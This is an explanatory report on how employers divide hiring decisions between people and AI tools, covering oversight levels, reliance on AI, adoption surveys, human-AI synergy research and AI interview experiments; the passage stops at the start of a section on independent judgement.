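# How people and AI systems share hiring and workplace decisions: roles, oversight and feedback

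## How do people and AI systems share decisions about hiring and work?

Employers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make many decisions about people. Software ranks job applicants, conducts first interviews, proposes shift rotas, drafts appraisals and helps managers choose whom to dismiss, usually with a person named as the final decision-maker. A *recommendation* is a score, rank, shortlist or written verdict that the software produces to inform a decision about someone. The *reviewer* is the person, such as a recruiter or line manager, who sees the recommendation and can accept or change it. An *override* is a reviewer's departure from the recommendation. *Human oversight* covers every arrangement that lets people understand, check, change or stop the system. Adding a reviewer does not guarantee a better decision, because a person and an AI together often do worse than the AI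 alone. It therefore matters who does each task and when.

Suppose an employer has ten vacancies for the same job and 1,000 people apply. Screening cuts them to a shortlist of 100, and interviews cut the shortlist to ten hires. The employer has rejected 900 people before anyone spoke to them. A recruiter who gave each application three minutes would need 50 hours for all of them but only five for the shortlist, and that difference is the main argument for automating the first cut. A ratio of 100 applicants per vacancy is realistic. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment, and its *Key findings* (2026) describe a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places.

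### From advertisement to offer

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, divide hiring into five stages: designing the job, sourcing candidates, screening them, interviewing, and making the offer. They interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025 about their use of generative AI, and the recruiters described using it well before anyone applies. At the first stage, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, drafts the advertisement and often much more. One director of recruitment has Google's Gemini transcribe his conversation with the hiring manager and sort it into themes. He gets interview questions and a scoring rubric from these themes, and they need little editing. He says his firm uses no AI for real hiring decisions, but the rubric determines what counts as a good answer for every applicant.

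Sourcing means finding candidates, including people who have not applied. Ranking models are a common tool for this. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes one used daily at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. The model scores how well the text of a CV matches the text of a job posting. The recruiter sees the highest-scoring people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs, and can work through that list or search by hand instead. Jobindex does not learn who gets the job, so it trained the model on candidates' replies to recruiters. A high score therefore indicates more about whether a candidate would welcome a recruiter's message than about whether they would do the job well.

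Screening often starts without AI. The ICO found employers using "kill questions", yes-or-no questions such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country, to filter out people they could not employ. Scored CVs and written answers, psychometric tests and behavioural games come next. LLMs have made the scoring easy to improvise. One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues prompts ChatGPT for a percentage match between a résumé and the job description. An LLM can also give reasons for its score, but those reasons may not be based on the résumé. In their review of the field, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) therefore recommend that a system mark each requirement as supported, contradicted or unknown and point to the passage it relied on. Otherwise, missing information can count as a failure to meet a requirement without anyone noticing. They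 also point out that later stages cannot recover a qualified person who was wrongly screened out.

Some employers use AI only to transcribe and summarise interviews. A recruiter who passes AI summaries to the hiring manager told Surati and colleagues that people very rarely go back to the transcript, so the manager is in effect judging the summary. Other employers use AI to score the transcript, or to predict personality from the language and tone of a video interview. The ICO saw this kind of prediction but no emotion detection. AI can also conduct the interview itself. In a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, which Zhao and Wei describe, a firm with 70,884 applications, mostly for entry-level service jobs, had an AI voice agent interview some of the applicants, while human recruiters evaluated the applicants and made the hiring decisions.

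People still decide who gets a job offer, at least formally. Zhao and Wei coded 40 works on recruitment AI and found none that established a safe way for a system to make the final employment decision alone.

Some products now combine several stages of hiring. Vendors call many of them agents, but Zhao and Wei reserve the word for a system that keeps track of a case, uses tools such as web search, and adapts its next step to what it finds. Such an agent might clarify what the employer wants, search databases and the open web for candidates, check each one against the requirements, and draft the first message. It can also make different kinds of errors, such as merging two people with the same name into one candidate or relying on an outdated web page.

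After hiring, the division of labour looks similar. Scheduling software forecasts demand and proposes a rota for a manager to adjust. Appraisal tools gather performance data or draft the review that a line manager signs. In a round of dismissals, a system may score roles or people before managers choose among them. There is little evidence on how often this happens. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), a survey by the résumé-builder site MyPerfectResume, found that 52% of employers reported using AI for workforce planning such as restructuring, but this doesn't show that AI chooses who is dismissed.

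### Loops and levels

Writers on oversight commonly distinguish three levels of human involvement, which Kaya and Bogers take from Methnani and colleagues (2021). A *human in the loop* takes part in every decision the system makes. A *human on the loop* supervises the system while it runs and steps in when needed, as people do with industrial robots. When the *human is out of the loop*, the system acts alone, which suits tasks like collision detection, where people react too slowly.

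A recruiter in the loop looks at each of the 1,000 applications and its score before rejecting anyone. A recruiter on the loop lets the system reject 900 applicants, watches the totals and opens a sample of applications. When the recruiter is out of the loop, the system sends the rejection emails and nobody reviews the decisions. An employer can easily combine two of these arrangements, with a recruiter in the loop for the remaining 100 applicants and nobody in it for the 900, and still say truthfully that a person chose every hire. The ICO found the tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement most noticeable when employers were rejecting people, and legal duties of oversight can depend on which arrangement the employer uses.

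The loop vocabulary treats the system as a single thing, whereas an older paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. In the example, software might collect and score all 1,000 résumés with no human help, propose a cut-off at rank 100 that the recruiter can move, and leave the emails to the recruiter. If the employer then lets the software apply the cut-off and send the emails as well, the software's recommendation becomes a decision, even though the scoring model is the same.

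Zhao and Wei draw a similar line for recruiting, between what a system is able to do and what its owner permits. Their scale of automation runs from A0 to A4:

- A0 extracts or rewrites text.
- A1 makes predictive recommendations over a fixed set of people or jobs.
- A2 supports a decision over several steps and hands the case to a person.
- A3 can search, ask questions or defer, but takes no consequential outside action.
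- A4 can contact people or change records in other systems.

Permission has its own four steps: observe, recommend, prepare an action for approval, and execute it. A voice interviewer has permission to execute interviews but not to hire. Of the 40 works, 24 are at A1 and only two at A4, although the reviewers picked the works by hand and do not present the counts as representative of the market. Companies can also reduce a tool's permissions. The job site Indeed paused the mode of its Apply For Me tool that submitted applications automatically, but kept the mode in which job seekers check each draft first.

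### Too much reliance and too little

*Overreliance* means that a reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* means that they reject a correct one. Two habits tend to produce these outcomes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to distrust an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than a person.

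A senior recruitment specialist whom Surati and colleagues interviewed offers a possible example of automation bias. An AI agent screens her applicants and approves about 15% of them, whom she can "almost blindly" move on to interview because they have passed the bot. She says she still feels in control because she is the one responsible. If the agent picked the right 15%, her lack of checking did no harm, but she does not collect the information needed to tell whether she relies on it too much.

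Recruiters can rely too much on AI assistance. Kaya and Bogers summarise experiments by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they received the higher-quality AI. This pattern is known as "falling asleep at the wheel", where good advice tempts people to stop making an effort. Kaya and Bogers also cite evidence of algorithm aversion, or at least a milder form of it. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) found that recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from an AI.

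Underreliance is harder to detect, because rejected applicants go elsewhere and nobody finds out how they would have done. One chief executive told Surati and colleagues that she had not wanted to hire a particular applicant because someone on her team already knew the person. She changed her mind after ChatGPT put the applicant on the shortlist and the take-home assessments looked very good. If the applicant was as good as the assessments suggested, rejecting that person would have been underreliance.

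### How many employers use these tools

The most useful adoption figures come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, a report by SHRM, the US association for human-resources (HR) professionals. SHRM surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 39% of organisations used AI in their HR function and 27% used it in recruiting. Among extra-large organisations, 60% used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. SHRM reports that the most common recruiting uses are writing job postings, screening and matching résumés, and scheduling interviews. SHRM sells AI credentials to its members and so has some interest in the topic, but its figures are much lower than the widely circulated ones.

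The most repeated of those is that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use AI to hire. Kaya and Bogers give it in roughly that form, as a reported figure for "algorithms and AI", and cite Jobscan, a company that sells job seekers tools for getting résumés past employers' software. But Jobscan counts companies that use an applicant tracking system, a database for storing, searching and following applications, which may or may not include AI. For its *Applicant Tracking System (ATS) Usage Report* (2026), Jobscan's staff checked the careers pages of all 500 companies and detected a tracking system at 487 of them, or 97.4%. They didn't contact any of the companies. The share was already 98.2% in 2018, years before LLMs were available to read résumés, and has barely changed since, which shows that it doesn't measure AI use. Fortune (2025) also treated tracking systems as AI when it cited the 2024 count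 of 492 companies as proof that AI hiring tools are ubiquitous.

Figures for rejection without human review are less reliable. In a 2024 Resume Builder survey reported by SHRM, 71% of business leaders said their organisation lets AI reject candidates without human oversight. In MyPerfectResume's 2026 survey, 65% of respondents said AI rejects applicants before any human review, and 14% said it rejects more than half of them. But CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that only 6% of the hiring managers Resume Genius surveyed for its 2026 report said AI could advance or reject people with limited human review. All three companies offer résumé-writing tools, and worry about automatic rejection helps sell them.

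Wording explains part of the gap. An employer whose software turns away everyone without a work permit can truthfully answer that it rejects people automatically. Resume Genius's survey offered a separate answer for such cases, and 19% said AI screens out some candidates using rules that humans set. A vice president at the HR software firm Pinpoint told SHRM that many recruiters automate rejection emails on basic criteria such as location, but that AI making nuanced hiring decisions by itself is still the exception. Other polls cover a different question. In one poll of nearly 1,400 full-time workers, reported by HR Dive, 35% of companies using AI reject candidates on its recommendation at any stage, and 39% do so only at the initial stages. A person could still approve every one of those rejections.

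The 65% and 71% figures also seem inconsistent with SHRM's. If only 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting, 65% cannot be using it to reject applicants. Even among the largest employers, only 60% use it anywhere in HR. The résumé sites may have polled a group more inclined to use AI, counted ordinary filters as AI, or both. Either way, their figures are not a reliable estimate for employers in general.

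Employers' own answers, though, may understate how much their tools decide. The ICO, which has no commercial interest in the result, concluded that some employers wrongly classify their tools as decision support when the tools may be making the decisions. Its report, as quoted by Chambers, says many employers engaged in automated recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions for part of the process. The regulator's sample was small and it gives no percentage, but it examined how employers actually ran their hiring. A hiring manager who reports in a survey that a human reviews every rejection may be describing a recruiter who rejects 900 candidates with one click.

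## Do people and AI together decide better than either alone?

A recruiter who rejects 900 applicants with one click doesn't change the quality of the software's decisions, but one who reads the applications and changes some of the results could make them better or worse. Researchers have tested how well people and AI decide together in hundreds of experiments, few of them about hiring. On average, people do better with an AI than without one, but the pair does worse than the better of the two working alone.

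*Augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the pair also does better than the AI alone. Suppose recruiters sort 70% of applications correctly by themselves, a screening tool sorts 85% correctly, and recruiters who use the tool reach 80%. The tool has improved the recruiters' accuracy by ten percentage points, but the employer would have gained another five by using the tool alone. A vendor can truthfully advertise the ten-point gain without mentioning that the tool is more accurate without the recruiters.

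### What the experiments found

The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* pools 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The experiments used different scores, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This measure subtracts the baseline's average score from the pair's, divides the difference by the standard deviation (roughly, how much scores vary between participants), and shrinks the result slightly to correct for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean a loss of about 2.3 points.

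On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy. They did perform better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation.

On decision tasks, where people choose between set options or give a number, people and AI together scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone. On tasks that involved creating content, such as writing a summary, they scored 0.19 above it. This gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Shortlisting and dismissing people are decision tasks, and drafting a job advertisement is a creation task.

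The pair's performance depended even more on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In the 121 results where people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). In the 249 results where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

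One of the experiments shows both patterns. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), some online workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and others identified birds in photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues report that on the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the pair 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

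This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Each group had about 25 people, and the "AI" was a set of prepared answers with a fixed number of mistakes. The researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate. The pair's 69% also seems to come from a group that saw warnings about the kinds of review the AI often got wrong. People who saw the AI's answers without these warnings did not do significantly better than people with no AI.

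Results also varied widely around the average. Among decision tasks scored on accuracy, the person and AI together outperformed each alone in 140 of 315 results, so an employer can't infer the effect of its own review process from the average. Publication bias is also possible, since journals may prefer studies in which teamwork succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of it in the synergy results, where it would probably have hidden losses rather than created them. They did find signs of it in the augmentation results, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high.

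### Have better models changed the picture?

The experiments ended before most of today's AI models existed. Their average synergy result rose from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, although the 2023 figure was not distinguishable from zero. Newer evidence does not continue that trend. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers that barely overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

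The second figure is based on much less evidence than the first. Only 54 of the 451 experiments gave results for the AI alone, so most research on working with generative AI cannot show whether the person added anything. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each step. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, the models in it must be older than the ones employers can buy now.

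In one medical trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only slightly higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group. Doctors with access had a median score of 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92% (Goh and colleagues, 2024, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026).

A more optimistic reading is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Every result came from a laboratory or online setting, and the typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session without finding out which were right. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. In those conditions,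 people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12, whereas they did worse by 0.17 when participants got no feedback.

Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and none of the experiments varied feedback on purpose, so something else about those ten papers might explain the difference. Even if the argument is right, it does not help employers much. Hiring resembles the experiments without feedback, because a recruiter typically waits months to find out how a hire worked out and almost never finds out about the people they rejected.

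### When does an override help?

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe how people's reliance on AI relates to the quality of their decisions. For yes-or-no decisions, let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r* the share of all cases in which the reviewer overrides it, and *p* the share of those overrides that correct an AI error.

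The pair is right in two situations. The reviewer may accept a correct recommendation, which happens in *a* − *r*(1 − *p*) of cases, because *r*(1 − *p*) is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer spoils. Or the reviewer may override a wrong one, which happens in *rp* of cases. Adding the two gives

pair accuracy = *a* + *r*(2*p* − 1).

The second term is positive only if *p* is greater than one half, so overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right.

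A recruiter might review 1,000 applications with a tool that judges 85% of them correctly, and override it on 200. If 40% of the overrides are right, the recruiter fixes 80 errors and creates 120, so accuracy falls to 81%. If 60% are right, the recruiter fixes 120 errors and creates 80, so accuracy rises to 89%. The override rate is 20% in both cases, so an employer can't tell from that rate alone whether review is working.

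If a reviewer cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, their overrides hit errors only as often as the AI makes them. Here, that is 15% of overrides rather than 40%, and accuracy drops to 71%. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, an earlier paper by Schoeffer and colleagues, points out that such a reviewer would become more accurate by following the AI more often, without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

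Overriding too often and choosing the wrong cases to override are therefore separate problems. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes the loss caused by relying on the AI too much or too little from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart. If only 40% of a recruiter's overrides are right, a rule against overriding would restore accuracy to the tool's 85%, but getting above 85% requires better choices about which recommendations to change.

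The fake-review experiment shows how hard that can be even with help. Each participant saw 30 reviews, and the AI was wrong about eight of them. Seven of those errors were among ten reviews that were either very short or full of exclamation marks. Some participants saw a warning that the AI was only 40% or 20% accurate on these types. Anyone who reversed the AI's answer on all ten and accepted the rest would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. Yet participants who saw the warnings did not do significantly better on those ten reviews than participants who didn't. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the warned participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

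### Why a better AI is harder to correct

As the AI improves, it makes fewer errors for the reviewer to find, while the number of correct recommendations that the reviewer might spoil goes up. Imagine a reviewer who catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 10% of its correct recommendations. The reviewer's skill stays the same in every row of this table:

| AI's accuracy | Cases overridden | Overrides that are right | Pair's accuracy |
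|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 72% | 81% |
| 85% | 17.5% | 51% | 85.5% |
| 95% | 12.5% | 24% | 88.5% |

The human reviewer makes the weakest AI's decisions 11 points more accurate but the strongest AI's decisions 6.5 points less accurate. A manager who tracks only the pair's accuracy could miss this, because the pair still gets more accurate each time the AI improves.

This might explain part of Vaccaro and colleagues' finding about who was better alone, since people have more to correct when the AI is weak. It can't explain why working together helped with birds but hurt with hotel reviews. The AI made the same number of mistakes in both tasks, so that difference must come from the people or the tasks.

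In practice, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the system's errors as it improves. The errors that remain in a good system are often difficult ones that people may miss too. People may also check less carefully when the advice is usually right, as the experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiments seem to have done. Both effects would make the share of correct overrides fall further than the table shows.

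A reviewer also cannot fix more errors than the AI makes. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewer overrides one case in five, at most a quarter of the overrides can be right. Even if the reviewer corrected every AI error, the pair would be right only 85% of the time. As the AI improves, reviewers therefore have to override it less often to avoid making decisions worse.

### What the person has to bring

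Synergy requires the reviewer to have something the AI lacks. This could be private information, such as an applicant explaining by phone that they spent a two-year gap on their CV finishing a relevant qualification. Or the reviewer could see the same CV but make different mistakes from the AI, and so recognise a foreign job title that the software misreads. The information also has to help predict how well the person would do the job. A feeling that someone would "fit in" is information the AI doesn't have, but it may be worthless. A manager who makes an exception to a job test because of that feeling is assuming that their hunches are right more than half the time.

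Sending people the cases on which the AI is least sure does not guarantee that people and AI will decide better together than either would alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people judged claims that the AI had low confidence about. Some kinds of AI help were the most useful when the AI was right but the most damaging when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain.

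Even two good judges who know how sure they should be can combine their opinions badly. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this for yes-or-no decisions. They assume that both parties are *calibrated*, meaning that when a party gives a 90% chance of yes, the answer is yes 90% of the time. A fixed rule for combining the two estimates can guarantee at least the accuracy of the *less* accurate party only if it essentially always follows the same party. The one exception is that the rule may switch to the other party when that party is completely certain.

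An invented example shows how combining can go wrong. A recruiter and a model each estimate the chance that an applicant would do well in the job:

| Applicants | Recruiter's estimate | Model's estimate | Would do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 4 |

The recruiter and the model are both calibrated. The recruiter gives 100 applicants a 90% chance of doing well, and 90 of them would. The recruiter gives the other 20 a 20% chance, and four of them would. The same figures hold for the model. Each alone makes the right decision for 106 of the 120 applicants, or 88%. Now suppose the employer follows whichever of the two is more confident. When they disagree, one is 90% confident that the applicant would do well and the other is 80% confident that the applicant would not, so the employer accepts the applicant. They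 disagree on 20 people, all of whom would be bad hires, so accuracy falls to 80%, lower than either achieves alone.

An employer that knew the whole table would reject those 20 people and be right about 116 of 120, or 97%. This synergy comes from knowing how the recruiter's and the model's errors overlap. Neither set of estimates would reveal that overlap on its own, however well calibrated. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that let other methods of combining judgements succeed. One is that the parties' errors are independent, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI. The other is that someone has learned from data how the parties' judgements and the outcomes are related. For hiring, this second condition would mean recording the recruiter's opinion, the model's score and what happened afterwards, including for some people the employer would normally have rejected.

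Without such data, Peng and colleagues' exception suggests that reviewers should override only obvious mistakes. If the software rejects a nurse for having no licence and the licence is on page two of the CV, the recruiter can safely correct the error. An override isn't guaranteed to be safe when the recruiter is only 95% sure, because the cases where they disagree with the model may be the ones they get wrong.

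### Is accuracy the right yardstick?

Accuracy counts every error equally, so it may miss some of what people contribute. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee of an early draft of the 2024 meta-analysis argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work to prevent rare but serious errors, and that average performance is a poor measure of how well they do this. In the final paper, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth having for this reason, even when the AI is more accurate and cheaper on average. They suggest weighting errors by how serious their consequences are.

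The override formula can account for one kind of error being worse than the other. Suppose an employer thinks that rejecting a good applicant is four times as bad as interviewing a poor one. Overturning a rejection prevents the worse error when the reviewer is right and causes the lesser one when the reviewer is wrong, so these overrides help on balance if more than 20% of them are right. When a reviewer overturns an approval, the two errors are reversed, so more than 80% of those overrides must be right. This employer should want its recruiters to focus on the 900 rejected applications, but many employers have people review only the shortlist.

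A more basic problem is that accuracy depends on what the system predicts. Jobindex's model predicts whether candidates will reply to recruiters. A recruiter who overrides it to choose someone better at the job could improve the hire but lower the measured accuracy. Experiments with fake reviews or bird photographs avoid this problem because they have a right answer. In hiring, an employer has to define a good decision before it can tell whether people or AI decide better.

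Fairness is also a reason to have a reviewer, but reviewers don't always make decisions fairer. The chief executive who nearly passed over an applicant because a colleague already knew them would have added an arbitrary reason of her own. An employer that relies on reviewers for fairness should compare outcomes for different groups before and after review. If overrides don't narrow unjustified gaps between groups, review isn't making decisions fairer, even if it makes them more accurate.

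Explanation and accountability don't require a recruiter to change many decisions. A recruiter can explain a rejection without overturning it. To be meaningfully accountable for decisions, the recruiter needs the knowledge and authority to overturn them, but doesn't have to do so often. With the 85% accurate tool and a recruiter whose overrides are right 40% of the time, overriding one case in five results in 40 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 than using the tool alone. Overriding one case in 50 results in four fewer, which an employer might reasonably accept in order to have someone who can step in.

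## Which parts of a hiring process should go to the AI and which to people?

Besides having a person catch the AI's mistakes, an employer can have the AI collect information for a person to judge, have both judge separately, or let the AI settle the easy cases alone. In the best-tested of these options, an AI conducts a structured first interview and a recruiter judges the applicant. This has worked well for entry-level and junior jobs with many applicants, although it can take applicants a lot of time.

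| Division of work | Strength | Typical failure | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI screens and a person decides | Saves the most reading time | Nobody sees the good applicants whom the AI rejected | Real hiring |
| The AI gathers evidence and a person judges it | Gives the person information that a CV lacks | Applicants drop out, or spend hours for nothing | Real hiring, in randomised experiments |
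| Both judge independently and a rule combines the results | Each can make up for the other's errors | A poor rule does worse than the better judge alone | Real applicants for the separate judgements, medicine for the combination |
| The AI decides clear cases and defers the rest | Spends scarce human time where it helps most | Nobody checks the AI's confident errors | Existing datasets, some of them medical, and synthetic job interviews |

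### The AI screens and a person decides

The software scores every application, and a recruiter reads those above a cut-off and chooses whom to interview. This saves most of the reading time and can also improve selection. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Cowgill (2020), which found that a machine-learning résumé screener selected better than human reviewers and led to more interviews for non-traditional candidates.

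The recruiter chooses only among the candidates the software lets through, and the design of the screening step affects who gets through. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, compared two ways of screening the same 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs. In the usual method, an LLM reads both documents and gives a verdict in one step. In the alternative, an AI agent for the employer and another for the candidate exchange evidence before deciding. With GPT-5.5, 39.3% of applications advanced under the alternative, compared with 33.3% under the usual method. Among 191 borderline pairs, the alternative raised the pass rate over three runs from 4.5% to 26.2% with GPT-5.5 and from 6.5% to 16.1% with Claude Opus 4.7.

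The two-agent method also rejected some applications that the one-step method advanced, so it wasn't simply more lenient. The experiment can't show which method would have found better employees because the pairs were constructed. But an employer that switched methods would send its recruiters a different set of people, even with the same model and applicants, and a recruiter who sees only the shortlist couldn't notice the difference.

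### The AI gathers evidence and a person judges it

Here the AI asks each applicant a set of job-related questions, follows up on the answers and passes a record to a recruiter, who makes the decision. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports the largest test of this arrangement, and an earlier version (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the design in detail. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large US and European companies, received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and found 67,056 eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 applicants to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

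The AI interviewer was a voice agent that spoke to applicants by phone. It told them at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. It followed the same guide as the human interviewers, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of language and analytical skills. In all three groups, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

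| Outcome, as a share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

Zhao and Wei, who cite the 2026 version, give the last increase as 18%. The percentages look large partly because few applicants got a job. For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more starts and eight more people still employed after a month.

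AI interviews led to more people starting the job, but those people were no more likely to stay. About 82% of the people who started were still there a month later, whichever kind of interview they had. The 2026 version also reports no decline in the productivity of the workers hired, although Zhao and Wei note that only some of them had performance records.

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones, partly because human interviewers more often stopped early when an applicant failed a basic requirement. Recruiters also scored AI-interviewed applicants higher, mainly by giving medium scores where they would otherwise have given low ones. Leniency could explain the extra offers, but not why 73% of the AI-interviewed applicants who accepted an offer started the job, compared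 with 69% of the others.

Another possible explanation is that some of the benefit comes from having someone other than the interviewer score the interview. Recruiters in the human group scored interviews they had conducted, while those in the AI group scored interviews they had taken no part in. An employer could get that part of the benefit without AI by having recruiters score each other's interviews.

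The firm's recruiters had not expected these results. Of the 173 who answered a survey after the experiment, 61% predicted that AI interviews would be lower in quality. Some 36% predicted fewer job offers and 15% predicted more, while 48% predicted worse retention and 13% predicted better.

Applicants were more welcoming of the AI, and 78% of those given a choice picked it over a person. Those who picked the AI had lower test scores on average. The procedure may have favoured the AI, because applicants who didn't choose in time received a call from the voice agent, which explained how it worked and then asked them to choose. Applicants assigned to the AI and those assigned to a person were about equally willing to recommend the firm. Those interviewed by the AI found the conversation less natural but were less likely to report gender discrimination (3.3% against 6.0%). Only 14% of those invited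 to the survey completed it.

The AI had practical drawbacks too. Applicants refused to continue with an AI in 5% of its interviews, and the system had technical problems in 7%. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as the human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The extra reviewing partly offsets the time saved on interviews.

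PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, and the researchers registered the study in advance. After the study ended, Jabarian became the firm's chief AI economist, an unpaid advisory post. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he cautions that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. The experiment doesn't show how voice AI would work for a job with 20 applicants and no standard set of questions.

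PSG was going to interview its applicants anyway, so the AI replaced a human interviewer. Aka and colleagues instead studied AI interviews where recruiters would normally have had only a résumé and a keyword-based score. The AI interview took 30 to 40 minutes and produced a report rating the candidate's skills. Two of the paper's four authors, Ansari and Yazdani, list an affiliation with micro1, the recruitment platform that owns the system.

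In the first of their two experiments, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them between recruiters who saw the report and recruiters who didn't. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone shortlisted, without knowing which recruiters had picked them. Of the candidates shortlisted by recruiters who saw the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. Only 140 candidates were shortlisted, so the true difference could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

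The second experiment made the AI interview part of the application for a junior software job. The researchers studied 34,493 applicants after removing people who had applied more than once. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group, and the pass rate in the final interview was 20 percentage points higher for finalists from the AI group. With only 70 finalists, that result is compatible with no effect. The recruiters in the AI group also had more applicants to choose from, which the researchers estimate could account for up to 4.5 of the 20 points.

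The report seems to help because résumés are unreliable. In the second experiment, about 21% of candidates who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI rated "Not Familiar". An outside developer who checked 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's skill ratings. In older data from the platform, the report was more useful for junior jobs. Aka and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a candidate who passed the final interview above one who failed, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the report raised this from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for the rest. Neither experiment measured how well anyone did the job.

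Three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview in the second experiment never completed it. The rest spent about 4,170 hours on it in total, and the researchers estimate that it saved recruiters 78 hours. Applicants therefore spent about 53 hours for each recruiter hour saved. The employer loses little if the people who drop out are less interested in the job. Aka and colleagues found some support for the idea that they are, since people who completed the interview and failed it were more likely than dropouts to report a new job on LinkedIn five months later.

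In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs to different kinds of interview or to none. One-way interviews, in which people record answers with no interviewer present, reduced the share who continued by 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview with a person. One-way interviews put off some of the most qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. Employers should therefore check who leaves at this stage before counting a smaller pool as a saving.

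### Both judge independently and a rule combines the results

Under this arrangement, the recruiter and the AI assess the same evidence independently, so the AI's score cannot sway the recruiter's judgement. A rule fixed in advance then combines the two assessments into one decision.

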